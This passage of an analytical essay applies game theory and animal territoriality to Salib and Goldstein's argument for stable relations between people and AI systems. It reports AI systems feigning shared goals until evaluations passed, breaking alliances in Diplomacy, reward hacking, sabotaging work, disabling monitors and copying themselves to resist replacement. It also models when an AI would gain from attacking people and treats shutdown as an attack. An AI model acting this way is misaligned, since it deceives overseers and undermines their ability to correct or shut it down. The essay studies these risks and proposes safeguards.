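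The speed of the change matters too. Goldstein cites work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that rational rivals can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power. AI is worrying here because abilities can appear suddenly as developers train larger models, and because AI systems may speed up the development of their successors.

### Partners that keep changing

A territory owner learns about its neighbours over weeks or years, but AI companies routinely replace their models. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it was retiring four models from ChatGPT. When a company replaces a model, people may have to learn how the new one behaves, much as an owner does when a newcomer takes over a neighbouring territory.

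Replacing an AI system damages the relationship more than ordinary turnover among neighbours does, because one partner is removing the other. In Salib and Goldstein's model, shutting down an AI system that has goals of its own counts as an attack. They point out that a company has the most reason to shut a system down when the system's goals differ from the company's. A system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less to it than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI systems most likely to come into conflict with people are therefore the least likely to have a long future with them.

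A known retirement date also weakens the incentive to keep trading. Suppose a model makes ten exchanges a day, each worth 3 units to it, and knows that its developer will retire it after 180 days. At the start, its 1,800 exchanges are worth 5,400 units, more than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful attack. Two weeks later, the remaining 1,660 are worth 4,980, less than an attack. If people can foresee this, they have a reason to shut the model down before then, and the model has a reason to expect a shutdown. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace through trade requires a game with no fixed number of rounds.

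An AI system might still value trade that continues after its retirement if its earnings would keep serving its goals, or if its successor shared those goals. The lasting partner could instead be the company, which would answer for each new model as a state answers for treaties signed by earlier governments. That would give customers some stability, but it would not give a model any reason to avoid conflict with the company.

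### Good behaviour while weak

People learn little from a history of peaceful dealings with an AI system if it would behave well for now whatever its goals. Suppose one in five systems would attack people if it were strong enough to win. If these systems know they are still too weak, they will behave like the rest, so after 1,000 peaceful dealings the chance that a given system is dangerous is still 20%.

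The record is more useful if dangerous systems make mistakes. If each had a 0.1% chance of giving itself away in any one dealing, about 37% would get through 1,000 dealings undetected. A clean record would then lower the chance that a system is dangerous from 20% to about 8%. But a more capable system might make fewer mistakes, so its clean record would be weaker evidence that it is safe.

AI systems can already behave well as part of a plan to defect later. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic deliberately gave a version of its model Claude unwanted goals. The model reasoned that it should pretend to share its developers' goals until it had passed its evaluations. They also mention CICERO, a system built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, which drew human players into alliances that it then broke. Neither case shows how often an ordinary model would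 do this, because researchers designed the first for deception and the second played a game in which betrayal can help a player win.

Past fights between animals mainly show which is stronger. People need to know what an AI system would do if it became the stronger side, and they can't learn this directly from dealings in which it never was. AI systems would have similar trouble judging people, since a company may keep its promises to a useful model and break them once a better one is available.

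### No agreed boundary

Neighbouring animals can use a hedge or a stream as a boundary and treat any crossing as a trespass. People and AI systems have not agreed on any equivalent boundary. Goldstein argues that this could make a conflict hard to contain, because rivals limit wars by using obvious lines that both recognise, such as coasts or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own, and the data centres they run on may be inside human cities.

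He suggests that people could create such lines on purpose, for example by giving AI systems their own territory in a place such as Antarctica. This would match the animal case most closely, but it might give AI systems a secure base from which to grow stronger. A boundary defined by ownership seems more practical. The law could specify which computers, money and data an AI system may use, and treat using anything else as trespass.

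Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private, at least where human safety is the aim. These limits could serve as boundaries too. But some are hard to settle, just as states struggle to agree on borders through strategic ground, because any compromise changes what each side can demand next. Goldstein points out that an AI system becomes weaker if it accepts an off-switch and stronger if it gains permission to improve itself.

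### Unequal power

Neighbours can punish a trespasser only if they can make it worse off. The effect of unequal power is easiest to see in the earlier threshold for restraint against an opponent that never forgives. Restraint requires the chance of meeting again to be at least (T − R)/(T − P), where R is the payoff from mutual restraint, T from trespassing alone and P from mutual hostility. The table shows this threshold for different payoffs.

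| Situation | R | T | P | Threshold | Average meetings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal neighbours | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| More to gain from a trespass | 3 | 20 | 1 | 0.89 | 9.5 |
| The same gain, with weak retaliation | 3 | 20 | 2.9 | 0.99 | 171 |
| Weak retaliation, but monitoring limits the gain | 3 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| Weak retaliation, but trade makes peace more valuable | 6 | 20 | 2.9 | 0.82 | 5.5 |

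When retaliation is weak, the stronger side loses only 0.1 at each later meeting, so these losses outweigh one large gain only if the relationship is likely to last a very long time. If the stronger side won so completely that it could take 5 at every later meeting, P would be higher than R, and restraint would never be the better choice, however long the relationship was likely to last.

This argument now applies mainly to people, who can switch off an AI system and expect little retaliation. Stable relations would therefore have to restrain people first, while they are stronger, and AI systems later, if those become stronger.

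An optimist can reply that the payoffs can change. Monitoring can reveal a trespass before the trespasser has gained much, which lowers T. If an AI system owns assets, courts can fine it or freeze them, which lowers P. Trade raises R. Salib and Goldstein compare peaceful cooperation between people and AI systems to that between cleaner fish and the predators whose teeth they clean. A cleaner probably couldn't do much to punish a predator that ate it, but the predator benefits from the cleaning. This comparison fits a very unequal relationship better than territorial neighbours do, because it doesn't depend on the weaker side's ability to retaliate.

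Stable relations would depend on the weaker side having something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could, even if AI systems were better at every task. Suppose an AI system could maintain its own servers using computing time worth 200 units to it, while a person would do the work for 50. The system would do better to hire the person, even if it could do the job faster and with less of every other resource. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it can persist however capable the system becomes.

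The argument fails if people use up the resource that the AI system is short of. If energy were scarce and the energy needed to support the worker could instead power computing worth 300 units, the system would do better without the worker. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and also that trade would not restrain an AI system so powerful that it could defeat people with almost no risk or losses. They expect only an extremely powerful system to be in this position. But comparative advantage shows only that trading with people can be better than ignoring them. Whether trading is better than taking what people own depends on how much a fight would destroy and how likely the AI system would be to lose.

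### Harm without hostility

Peaceful relations don't prevent accidents. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI system that researchers trained to race a boat in a video game. It got points for hitting targets along the course, so it learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. A badly specified goal caused this behaviour without any conflict between the system and its designers. A more powerful system could cause serious damage in the same way, and neither trade nor the threat of retaliation would help if it did not recognise the damage as a breach of peaceful relations.

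A developer and its AI agents could also work well together while the agents harmed an outsider, such as the company that agents attacked during testing in July 2026.

Fewer conflicts may not mean less harm. Suppose stable relations cut minor conflicts, each causing 1 unit of harm, from 100 a year to 20. Suppose they also let AI systems acquire enough resources to raise the yearly chance of a 10,000-unit disaster from 0.1% to 1%. Expected harm would rise from 110 units a year to 120.

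Salib and Goldstein consider the objection that rights would make AI systems more dangerous by making them richer. They reply that a system that needs only a little more wealth to become a threat is already hard to control, since it could get resources by persuading people to help it or by copying itself to other computers. This is fair, but legal rights could still make the process faster and harder to stop. Whether rights reduce the overall risk depends on whether they lower the motive to attack more than they increase the means to do it.

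### Arrangements that could help

A deposit could make up for weak retaliation. An AI system would leave some of its assets with an independent party and forfeit them if it broke an agreement. With R at 3 and T at 20, a deposit of 17 would remove any gain from a trespass, even if the two sides never met again. This would work for theft or fraud but not for an attack that overthrew the courts, because the independent party must be able to keep the deposit afterwards. Companies could also leave deposits to make their promises to AI systems more credible.

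Developers could reduce the damage from turnover by storing retired models instead of deleting them and by honouring any agreements made with them. To address shifts in power, Goldstein proposes limiting how quickly AI systems improve and better measuring what they can do. Slower improvement would also give people time to observe a system at one level of power before it reached the next. He also favours property and contract rights, because more trade would give both sides more to lose from conflict.

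The case for these arrangements rests mostly on theoretical models and evidence about people, but researchers could test parts of it on AI systems. Salib and Goldstein describe evaluations in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some deliberately made mistakes in their work, tried to disable the mechanisms monitoring them, or tried to copy themselves to other servers. Researchers could repeat such tests and offer the model a credible agreement about its retirement in a randomly chosen half of them. If models with an agreement resisted less, that would be evidence that a more secure future can reduce conflict. A model might also resist less because the offer made it suspect a test, so researchers would need a comparison group that received an equally unusual message without a promise.

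Another experiment could test whether models that behave well while weak still do so once they are powerful. Researchers would record the behaviour of many different models with limited access, then put the same models in a simulation where each seemed able to take control without being stopped. If the models with the best records were no less likely to take control, people should give such records little weight. If they were less likely to, the result would be harder to rely on, because a capable model might recognise the simulation and behave well for that reason.

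Evidence from actual use would avoid this problem, but it could be biased because careful developers would probably be the first to adopt deposits or retirement agreements, and they might have fewer incidents anyway. Similarly, states may settle the borders that were least likely to cause a war. A regulator could reduce this bias by using a lottery to decide the order in which developers adopt the arrangements, then comparing those that had adopted them with those still waiting. Within a few years, such a trial could measure the effect on fraud, unauthorised access and resistance to shutdown, but not on war between people and AI systems, because even a large change in the chance of so rare an event would probably not show up in the results.
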